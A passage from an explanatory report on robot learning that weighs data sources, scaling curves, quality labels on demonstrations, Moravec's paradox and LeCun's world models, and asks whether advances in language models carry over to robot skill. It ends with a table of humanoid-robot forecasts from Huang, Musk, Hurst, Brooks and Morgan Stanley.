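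Goldberg's view may be too pessimistic for simpler handling tasks. A real robot running the policy from *MolmoB0T*, which learned from large-scale simulation, nearly always succeeded at putting everyday objects into a tray or box, though most of the objects were rigid.

Building the scenes is another bottleneck, because a person has to design each kitchen and fill it with things. Google DeepMind had its general model Gemini 4 Argon build practice scenes for Gemini Robotics 2.5. This could make simulated data much more varied, but it does less to make contact accurate, because a bag in a new kitchen still moves according to the simulator's physics.

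### Robots' own attempts

Robots that already do useful work can record data at almost no extra cost. Ambi's machines have sorted 100 million parcels, and the company kept data on every one. It first wanted the records for maintenance, to spot a worn suction cup or a camera that somebody had knocked. Over four years the records added up to 22 years of robot time, or about seven seconds per parcel.

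Data from robots already at work lacks variety. Factories around the world had more than four million industrial robots in 2023, but most repeat one task in one place, so recording them for a second year would add little to the first year's data. A robot also has to be fairly good at a job before anyone will let it practise on real work.

Ai and colleagues tested the value of robots' own attempts by training a version of π0.7 without them. This version did worse than the full model on all four tasks they tried (two kinds of laundry folding, making espresso and building boxes), and successes per hour fell most. Some of the excluded recordings came from robots that had practised with Recap, the company's reinforcement learning method, so the full model was partly copying specialists that were already very good. It matched those specialists on all four tasks with a single model.

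### Does more data reliably help?

For language models, developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve if they add data. Generalist reported something similar for its robot models in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025). The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, fine-tuned them on particular tasks, and measured how far their predicted movements were from those in recordings they had not seen. Generalist found that the error followed a power law:

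L(D) = (C / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and C and α are constants that depend on the task. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data, and if it were 0.5, four times as much. A company's costs therefore depend heavily on α.

Models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters eventually stopped learning from new data, which Generalist calls ossification, while larger models kept improving. But larger models are harder to use on robots because they take longer to produce each movement.

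The curves measure prediction error, and a small error in predicting a movement can be harmless in open air but make the task fail at the rim of a socket. They therefore don't show how many more hours of data would raise a success rate from 96% to 99.9%. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 doesn't show this either, because the data less than doubled and the other changes to the model probably account for a good part of the gain.

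### When more data makes a robot worse

People fold shirts at different speeds and with different amounts of care. A policy that learns from all of them without knowing which recordings were good will imitate the mixture:

p(a | o, ℓ) = Σ p(m | o, ℓ) × p(a | m, o, ℓ)

The sum is over the possible values of m, which describes how the person did the task. If 70% of the folds in the data are sloppy, roughly 70% of the robot's folds will be sloppy, and adding more sloppy recordings raises that share. Developers have usually responded by discarding the poorer recordings.

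Ai and colleagues instead gave π0.7 the value of m by labelling each recording. There are three kinds of label:

- the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 movements (at 50 movements a second, "2000" means about 40 seconds);
- a quality score from 1 to 5, which a person assigns;
- a note on whether the robot made a mistake in that stretch of the recording, such as missing a grasp.

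When the robot is working, the software always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. It sets the length so that only 15% of the recordings of the task are shorter. The model can then learn how cloth behaves from a slow, clumsy fold without learning to fold that way.

To test this, the team sorted its recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained eight models from scratch, on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% or all of the data, each with and without labels. With labels, the robot kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell, whereas adding the poorer recordings without labels could make it worse. The experiment suggests that companies have been discarding useful data, but it covers only one familiar task, so it doesn't show that labels help with new ones.

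### Variety

In a second experiment, Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of their data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks such as wiping headphones.

This is the most direct evidence that the number of hours is a poor measure of what a robot can learn from a collection. But the most varied fifth of the data probably also contained the recordings most similar to the test tasks, so removing it may have hurt the robot more by taking away a few similar tasks than by reducing variety in general. The team acknowledges that such large collections are hard to divide cleanly.

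Developers can also get more out of the recordings they already have. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) first showed how little one policy relied on its instructions. It moved in the requested direction 98% of the time when the image fitted the instruction, but only 35% of the time when the image came from a recording of the opposite movement. They then cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short pieces, described each in words, and trained a policy on the words and movements without the images. Mixing this with ordinary training raised success on real tasks to 83.3%, 45 points higher than with no pretraining, without any new robot data. Part of that gain would have come from any pretraining, but training on the described pieces alone also beat ordinary pretraining alone.

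### Engineering first

In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) proposes combining learning with "good old-fashioned engineering" instead of waiting for 100,000 years of data. Engineers use physics, careful calibration and purpose-built hardware to make a robot good enough at one job that customers will buy it. The robot collects data as it works, the data improves the model, and the better robot attracts more customers. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel and gives Waymo's robotaxis as an example.

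Much of the engineering at Ambi had nothing to do with AI. Dex-Net's laboratory system had a scale under the bin to detect when an object had left it. The commercial machines needed the right suction cups, lighting and wiring, and a way to avoid jams. At first, their grasps succeeded more than 90% of the time, which was enough to sell the machines because a dropped parcel does little harm.

Roboticists disagree about how long such methods will be needed. Goldberg describes two camps, one that relies on physics and models of the environment and a newer one that expects data to be enough. Six roboticists debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at a large conference in Atlanta in May 2025, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Results since then give each side some support. GEN-1 learned from data on a scale few people expected so soon, while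 TiPToP did well on the *MolmoSpaces* tests without learning from robot demonstrations.

Goldberg is Ambi's chief scientist, so he has a stake in the approach, but the company's 22 years of data show that it can work for one job. It is less clear that the approach leads to a general-purpose robot. Another 100 million parcels would double Ambi's data but add little variety, and π0.7 seemed to need variety to handle new tasks. Goldberg would address this by moving into neighbouring jobs one at a time, from warehouses to factories, then hospitals, and finally homes. As a first step, Ambi has built a machine that stacks parcels on pallets as well as sorting them.

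## Will progress in digital AI carry over to robots?

Physical data is slow and expensive to collect, while AI that learns from text and images keeps improving without it. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) describes a widespread belief in San Francisco that AI in data centres will soon take over intellectual work, and that AI in humanoid bodies will take over physical work.

We can make the disagreement about this belief more precise by asking how much robots would improve if language models kept getting better at reasoning but nobody recorded any more physical data.

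Few people in the field would answer "not at all" or "as good as people". They differ mainly over which of a robot's abilities would improve. Suppose that in a household task the robot has to recognise the objects (K), choose the right steps (P), judge positions (S) and move skilfully (M), and that each of these goes right or wrong independently:

chance of success = K × P × S × M

If we invent values of 95% for K, 70% for P, 80% for S and 60% for M, the robot succeeds 32% of the time. If better language models made K and P perfect, it would succeed 48% of the time. Making S perfect as well would raise this to 60%, and any further gain would require the robot to move better. Capable robots should therefore arrive soon if M rises with better general models, but progress should level off if M improves only through physical practice.

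Developers can use a better language model in robotics in several ways. They can build a vision-language-action model (VLA) on it, use it as a planner, or let it control the robot directly. They can also give it engineering work, such as labelling recordings or building simulated scenes. An experiment on one of these uses is weak evidence about the others.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known reason for doubt in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

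Moravec explained this by evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and believed it seems difficult only because people have not had time to become good at it.

Physical Intelligence attributes the same pattern to a lack of data. People don't post instructions on how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because they already know how and couldn't put it into words. If that is the main cause, the paradox will weaken as companies record more physical work. Better reasoning alone would not end it, because the text that models learn from doesn't contain the missing information.

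The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He argues that nobody has tested it, and that it seems true because of the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Thousands of tasks, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, are easy for both people and computers, and nobody finds them interesting. Many others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. If researchers leave out those two groups, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, so the pattern results from how they chose the tasks.

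A weaker version of the paradox survives this objection. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) states that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s. This version undermines the inference that a model able to do advanced mathematics will soon be able to fold trousers, but it gives no reason to think that robots must stay clumsy.

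Moravec's own examples hold less well than they did. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, and Narayanan notes that people have since stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox. Humanoids now run and do backflips. Newman still counts some visual problems as unsolved, such as picking an object out of clutter and working out where to grasp it, but the largest remaining gap is in the use of hands. The paradox has been a poor forecast, but in December 2026 it still describes a real difference, over a narrower range of skills than in 1988.

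### Hours of research and minutes of housework

Narayanan also doubted the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for AI. He argued that this is true only in closed domains like chess, and that AI able to replace experts in open-ended work such as scientific research was still a long way off. That prediction has dated quickly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

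Robot tasks are much shorter than those of digital agents. When Physical Intelligence gave its models a memory in March 2026, it presented tasks longer than ten minutes as an advance. Digital agents therefore seem to be ahead by at least ten times, but the two measures differ too much for a ratio between them to be reliable.

OpenAI measures a task by how long a person would need to do it, while robotics companies usually report how long the robot took. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so a ten-minute robot task may be only one to three minutes of human work. Measured in human time, the gap between digital AI and robots is wider than it looks from the reported times.

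Task length is also a less reliable guide to difficulty in physical work than in research. A longer research task usually involves more decisions, so its length roughly indicates how hard it is. In physical work, the hard part may last a second. A person seals a zip bag almost at once, but Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts. Physical Intelligence's robot made espresso for 13 hours by repeating a task that takes a few minutes, which is good evidence of endurance but not of long-range planning.

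Mistakes are also harder for a robot to undo. An agent that writes faulty code can read the error message and restore the old version, but a robot that drops a jar of sauce now has a harder task than the one it started with. Even the 46% figure doesn't describe research work in general, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably favour those an agent might manage.

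A fairer comparison would time ordinary adults doing jobs in a house they had never visited, then measure how often robots completed jobs of each length. Robots would probably still be far behind.

### The case that web knowledge becomes skill

Karol Hausman worked on RT-2 at Google before co-founding Physical Intelligence. Lee reports that Hausman told an interviewer the Taylor Swift test was the moment "where it clicked for us". He was excited that the model had connected knowledge from the internet to a robot's motion.

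Physical Intelligence, whose co-founders also include Sergey Levine, has developed a more careful version of this position. In an essay, the company accepts that language models alone can't solve physical tasks. It argues that a VLM supplies a "theoretical" understanding of the task, while robot data supplies the skills. The data must cover enough different behaviours for the model to learn how words relate to movements in general, but it doesn't have to cover every task. After that, each new task should need less data, and higher-level decisions should replace basic skills as the limiting factor.

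In the thought experiment, better reasoning would help a robot much only if it had a broad set of skills. The best evidence for such a threshold comes from the company's air fryer test, where spoken instructions helped π0.7 greatly but barely helped π0.5 or π0.6. A better planner is therefore much more useful once the policy can follow its instructions.

It is harder to show that knowledge from the web made the difference. BusinessGhana quotes Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, as saying it is "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from". π0.7 was trained on web data, recordings of other tasks and at least two recordings of air fryers, and nobody has trained versions leaving out each in turn to see which were necessary.

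### LeCun's case against starting from language

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks the field has chosen the wrong foundation. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that language models have succeeded "because language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). He said they can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no domestic robots. *Yann LeCun*, a January 2026 summary of his conversation there, extends the criticism to vision-language-action models (VLAs).

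His main argument concerns prediction. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports a talk in which he said that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this makes them bad at choosing actions. He wants a world model f that takes the present state s and an imagined action a, and predicts the next state:

s′ = f(s, a)

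A robot could then predict the results of different actions before choosing one. It would predict that lifting a full jug by its rim would cause a spill, and consider the handle instead. A policy trained by imitation doesn't make this comparison. It produces the movement a person would probably have made, and if nobody in the recordings lifted a jug that full, it has little relevant data to draw on.

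Unlike video generators, LeCun's world models predict an abstract description of the scene, leaving out details that don't matter. This part of his view has some support, since predicting compact codes instead of finished pictures helped both Huang and colleagues' ForeWAM and Lin and colleagues' version of π0.5. However, both systems still learn from demonstrations, and Lin and colleagues' system is a VLA, so they are also evidence that developers can add prediction to the existing approach without abandoning it.

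His evidence from the lack of domestic robots is weaker. It shows that today's language models are not enough, but a shortage of physical data or of good hands would have the same result. He also told the Brown audience that language systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world. That was an exaggeration even in April, and general models have since controlled real robot arms successfully. LeCun has a financial interest in the question as well, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. (Hausman's company is worth far more than that if the opposite view is right.)

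### Learning from fewer mistakes

Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind complains that robots need far more practice than people do to learn from their mistakes, according to The Next Web's paraphrase.

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's remark that no machine can do what a ten-year-old can. A ten-year-old who has been awake for 14 hours a day has had about 51,000 hours of experience. Generalist trained GEN-1 on 500,000 hours of recordings, roughly ten times as much, yet the model is far less versatile than a child. The comparison is a little unfair, because evolution shaped the child's brain and the child chooses what to practise, whereas GEN-1 learned from other people's movements. But it suggests that adding more recordings of the same kind may be a slow way to match a child's versatility.

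Better reasoning could help robots, because a robot that works out why it failed can change its approach without retraining. Berman and colleagues found that general models often improved at a navigation task after a few practice runs, but the same models failed to learn a longer course after twenty. Knowing the cause of a mistake may also be of little use for a skill like riding a bicycle, since people can describe exactly why they fell off and still repeat the mistake.

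### The doubts about humanoids

An October 2026 MIT Technology Review report on humanoid robots collected several of these doubts. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the boldest forecasts assume that the advances behind chatbots can give robots humanlike movement, an assumption many researchers reject. Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics also says the idea that more training data is the answer is fundamentally flawed. He says it is easy to make a robot look like a person but much harder to make it move like one.

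The report is most persuasive about what robots do outside the laboratory. Agility's deployed robots handle only simple jobs such as moving bins. The $20,000 1X Neo, sold as a home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Demonstrations often hide that a person is controlling the robot or that its actions are scripted. Newman adds that a video may show the only success in a hundred attempts.

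Its claim that the most advanced robots are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data is too strong as a general statement. π0.7 succeeded in 60–80% of attempts at short tasks that its developers had not set out to record. The claim is closer to the truth for long or complex tasks. A July Wired article, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* (2026), makes the more limited claim that AI models can't yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

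### Does a better VLM make a better policy?

If progress in digital AI carries over automatically, a VLA built on a better VLM should control a robot better. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by building otherwise identical policies on nine openly available VLMs.

The researchers added as little as possible to each VLM. One extra token collects information from the image and instruction, and a small network turns it into an action chunk. These parts make up less than 1% of the parameters, so differences between the policies should come mostly from the VLMs. Each policy received a single camera image and no proprioception, and the researchers trained all of its parameters on robot demonstrations.

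They used three sets of simulated tasks. In Calvin, the policy learns in three settings and then attempts chains of five tasks in a fourth. In SimplerEnv, it learns from recordings of a real robot and then has to stack a cube and move a carrot, an aubergine and a spoon in simulation. Libero-Long has ten longer tasks in which the objects' starting positions vary. The table shows six of the nine VLMs.

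| VLM | Parameters | Calvin: tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv: success rate | Libero-Long: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

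Kosmos-2, a small vision-language model (VLM) from 2023, had the best score on the SimplerEnv robot benchmark and the worst on Calvin. The largest model did not lead on any of the benchmarks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared these results with the VLMs' scores on general questions about images. The two sets of scores were closely related on Calvin but apparently unrelated on SimplerEnv and Libero-Long. The researchers conclude that a VLM's general ability poorly predicts how well it will control a robot.

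That conclusion is fair for the tests as a whole, but the tests differ in important ways. Calvin puts the policy in an unfamiliar setting, where a better understanding of images should help, and it did. Libero belongs to a family of benchmarks on which policies can do well by memorising movements, so a better VLM is less likely to raise the score. The SimplerEnv scores come from 96 attempts per model, and the team reported the best result from several checkpoints, so gaps of ten points may be due to chance. RT-2's results are consistent with Calvin's, since its larger version did much better than the smaller one mainly in unfamiliar conditions.

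These tasks, such as moving a carrot to a plate, don't need much reasoning either, so a model that reasons better has little advantage. *VLM4VLA* is therefore good evidence that a more capable VLM doesn't bring better motor skill, but almost no evidence about planning. The models it tested were also far smaller than the general models that now direct robots.

### Teaching a VLM about space

In a study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, improving the VLM abilities that seem closest to robot control did not produce better robot policies. They tested seven kinds of additional training, including pointing at places in an image, estimating distances and predicting depth. The training improved the skills it targeted. One VLM became about 20% better at pointing, and another set of exercises raised its score on questions about robot recordings by 60%. But none of the resulting policies beat the one built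 on the original VLM on the Calvin benchmark, and most were slightly worse.

Yu, Fan and colleagues found the opposite with GroundingPI, whose skill at locating objects was associated with better control in five of six tests. They trained their model much more extensively on locating objects, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave some extra training to VLMs that were already trained, which may have damaged other abilities. Locating the right object may also help more in cluttered scenes than in Calvin's. The two papers differ in too many other ways to show why their results disagree.

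In a further experiment, the team froze the image encoder, and the policy built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 4.06 tasks to 2.82 on Calvin and lost almost half its successes on SimplerEnv. Freezing the table that converts words into numbers made little difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues take this to mean that vision, not language, is the bottleneck. However, the word table is a small part of what processes language, and the main language network kept learning in both cases, so the comparison between vision and language is uneven.

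They also checked whether the encoder merely had to get used to simulated pictures. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real photographs, then built a policy on it with the encoder frozen. The policy succeeded in 45.7% of attempts when the encoder had been trained in the first stage, but in only 28.0% when it had been frozen then too, almost the same as with no first stage (27.6%). Since all the photographs were real, unfamiliar graphics can't explain the difference. The encoder had to learn to extract different information, perhaps exactly where a handle's edge is rather than that it is a handle.

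The benefit nearly disappeared when the encoder kept learning during the final training, as it normally does. Success rose only from 56.3% to 59.4%. So ordinary robot training can supply the missing information, but that information has to come from data about movement.

### With and without robot pretraining

Physical Intelligence's "Robot Olympics" compared models on real robots. After fine-tuning, π0.6 succeeded in about half of its attempts, while a standard VLM without the earlier robot training never succeeded.

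The VLM presumably had plenty of information about keys and locks, but with less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks, that was not enough for it to learn how to turn a key. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that general knowledge turns into skill by itself. Although the company ran the comparison to show the value of its own product, a result of zero is hard to interpret favourably.

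The RT-2 experiments made the reverse comparison, and a model trained from scratch on robot data did far worse in unfamiliar conditions than one that started from a VLM. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also saw performance collapse on Calvin and SimplerEnv when they trained policies without a pretrained VLM. Vision-language pretraining and training on robot data therefore each seem to be of little use without the other, which is roughly what Physical Intelligence argues. This counts against the view that language models are irrelevant to robots.

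The Olympics also showed a limit set by hardware rather than training. Physical Intelligence completed the hardest task in three of the five categories. It considered the other two impossible for its robot because the gripper was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules did not allow. A better model might have led the robot to use a tool, but the gripper would still have been too wide for the sleeve. Newman similarly notes that some robot hands match the human hand in one respect, such as the number of joints, but none match its combination of strength, sensitivity and durability.

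### Which abilities carry over?

**Object knowledge** carries over best. RT-2 could find a celebrity who appeared nowhere in its robot data, and this kind of knowledge should keep improving as VLMs improve, as long as robot training doesn't erase it. The exception is information about a particular household. As Newman points out, a robot has to know where the supplies are and how its owner likes a meal cooked, and neither is on the web.

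**Planning** also carries over well if the policy can carry out the planner's instructions. Adding a general VLM to π0.5 raised its success rate on Galanti and colleagues' multi-step tasks from zero to 100%, with some help from a grasping program. Planners have been weaker at checking whether a person has taken the butter, although the models that failed that test are now more than a year old.

The evidence on **spatial judgement** is mixed. Newer general models navigate better than older ones, so progress in digital AI is helping. But GPT-6 Astra missed grasps by centimetres when it worked from pixels alone, and Claude Mythos Preview did much better with a cursor that measured distance. Developers can compensate for much of this weakness by giving the model instruments, which requires no demonstrations and may be more practical than waiting for better judgement.

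**Motor skill** carries over least when developers build a policy on a VLM, as *VLM4VLA* and the Olympics show. But a general model that controls the robot directly can sometimes use reasoning in place of practised skill. When GPT-6 Astra had touch readings, it inserted a tube in 99% of attempts by feeling for the obstruction and trying another angle. People assemble unfamiliar furniture from a diagram in much the same way, slowly and with frequent corrections. On NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 benchmark, the best system directed by a general agent also scored well above the best VLA.

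This method works when the scene doesn't change while the model computes its next action. A tube stays in place during that time, but milk keeps flowing, and Astra did have trouble with pouring. Faster models would extend the method to more tasks, so some progress in digital AI would also improve robots' motor skills. Catching a slipping glass would still require a response within a fraction of a second, which only a trained policy can currently produce.

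These results don't show what a model can learn from text and images alone, because Astra's training data, which OpenAI keeps private, may include recordings of robots. What the training data included makes no difference to a buyer. OpenAI was confident enough in its general models to disband its separate robotics team in November.

On this evidence, robots would keep improving even if physical data collection stopped. They would get better at long tasks made up of slow, forgiving steps, such as putting away shopping, but would improve much less at tying bin bags.

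### Forecasts

Published forecasts range from this year to the middle of the century. The last column lists what each forecaster seems to assume, which they don't always state. *Media Monitor* is the source for Huang, Musk, Hurst and Morgan Stanley.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it seems to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, January 2026 | Humanoids match human-level ability during 2026 | Advances in digital AI reach robots within months |
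| Elon Musk of Tesla, reported October 2026 | Optimus could go on public sale by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000 | A robot limited to simple factory tasks in January 2026 becomes worth buying within two years |
| Yann LeCun, April 2026 | By 2031, at best, researchers are convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence | The field needs world models, and they take years to develop |
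| Jonathan Hurst of Agility, reported October 2026 | Robots do useful work in homes in about 2036 | More training data is not enough |
| Rodney Brooks, 2025 | Humanoids are plentiful by about 2040 but look like neither people nor today's machines | Today's designs will not become dexterous |
| Morgan Stanley, reported October 2026 | Nearly 1 billion humanoids by 2050 | Robots become cheap and general enough for a huge range of jobs |

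Huang's forecast has less than a month left and will almost certainly prove wrong. Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November, folded trousers in 40% of attempts.

Musk's forecast is about sales, so it could come true without showing whether robots can generalise. A company can sell a home robot that depends on remote operators, as the 1X Neo shows. Hurst's forecast is about useful work, which is closer to what people want to know, though they may disagree about what counts as useful. Hurst sells robots for warehouses, so slow progress in homes would not hurt his business.

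*Media Monitor* gives shipments of roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025. If about that many were in use at the end of the year, the total would have to grow by 56% every year until 2050 to reach Morgan Stanley's number. Other technologies have grown that fast for a decade, but 25 years is a long time to keep it up, and sales on that scale would be hard to explain unless the robots could do many jobs unsupervised.

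Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, which builds humanoids, told a reporter he wasn't sure the company believed in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future", according to Longreads (2025).

Narayanan thinks such forecasts deserve little trust, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Most of the ideas behind the 2012 advance in computer vision dated from the 1980s and became practical only when researchers began using graphics chips, so a breakthrough in robotics could also come suddenly and from existing methods. He expects the effects of a breakthrough to take much longer. Factories needed about 40 years to replace steam with electricity, and Waymo was testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Hurst could therefore be underestimating what robots will be able to do in 2036 and still be right that few homes will have one.
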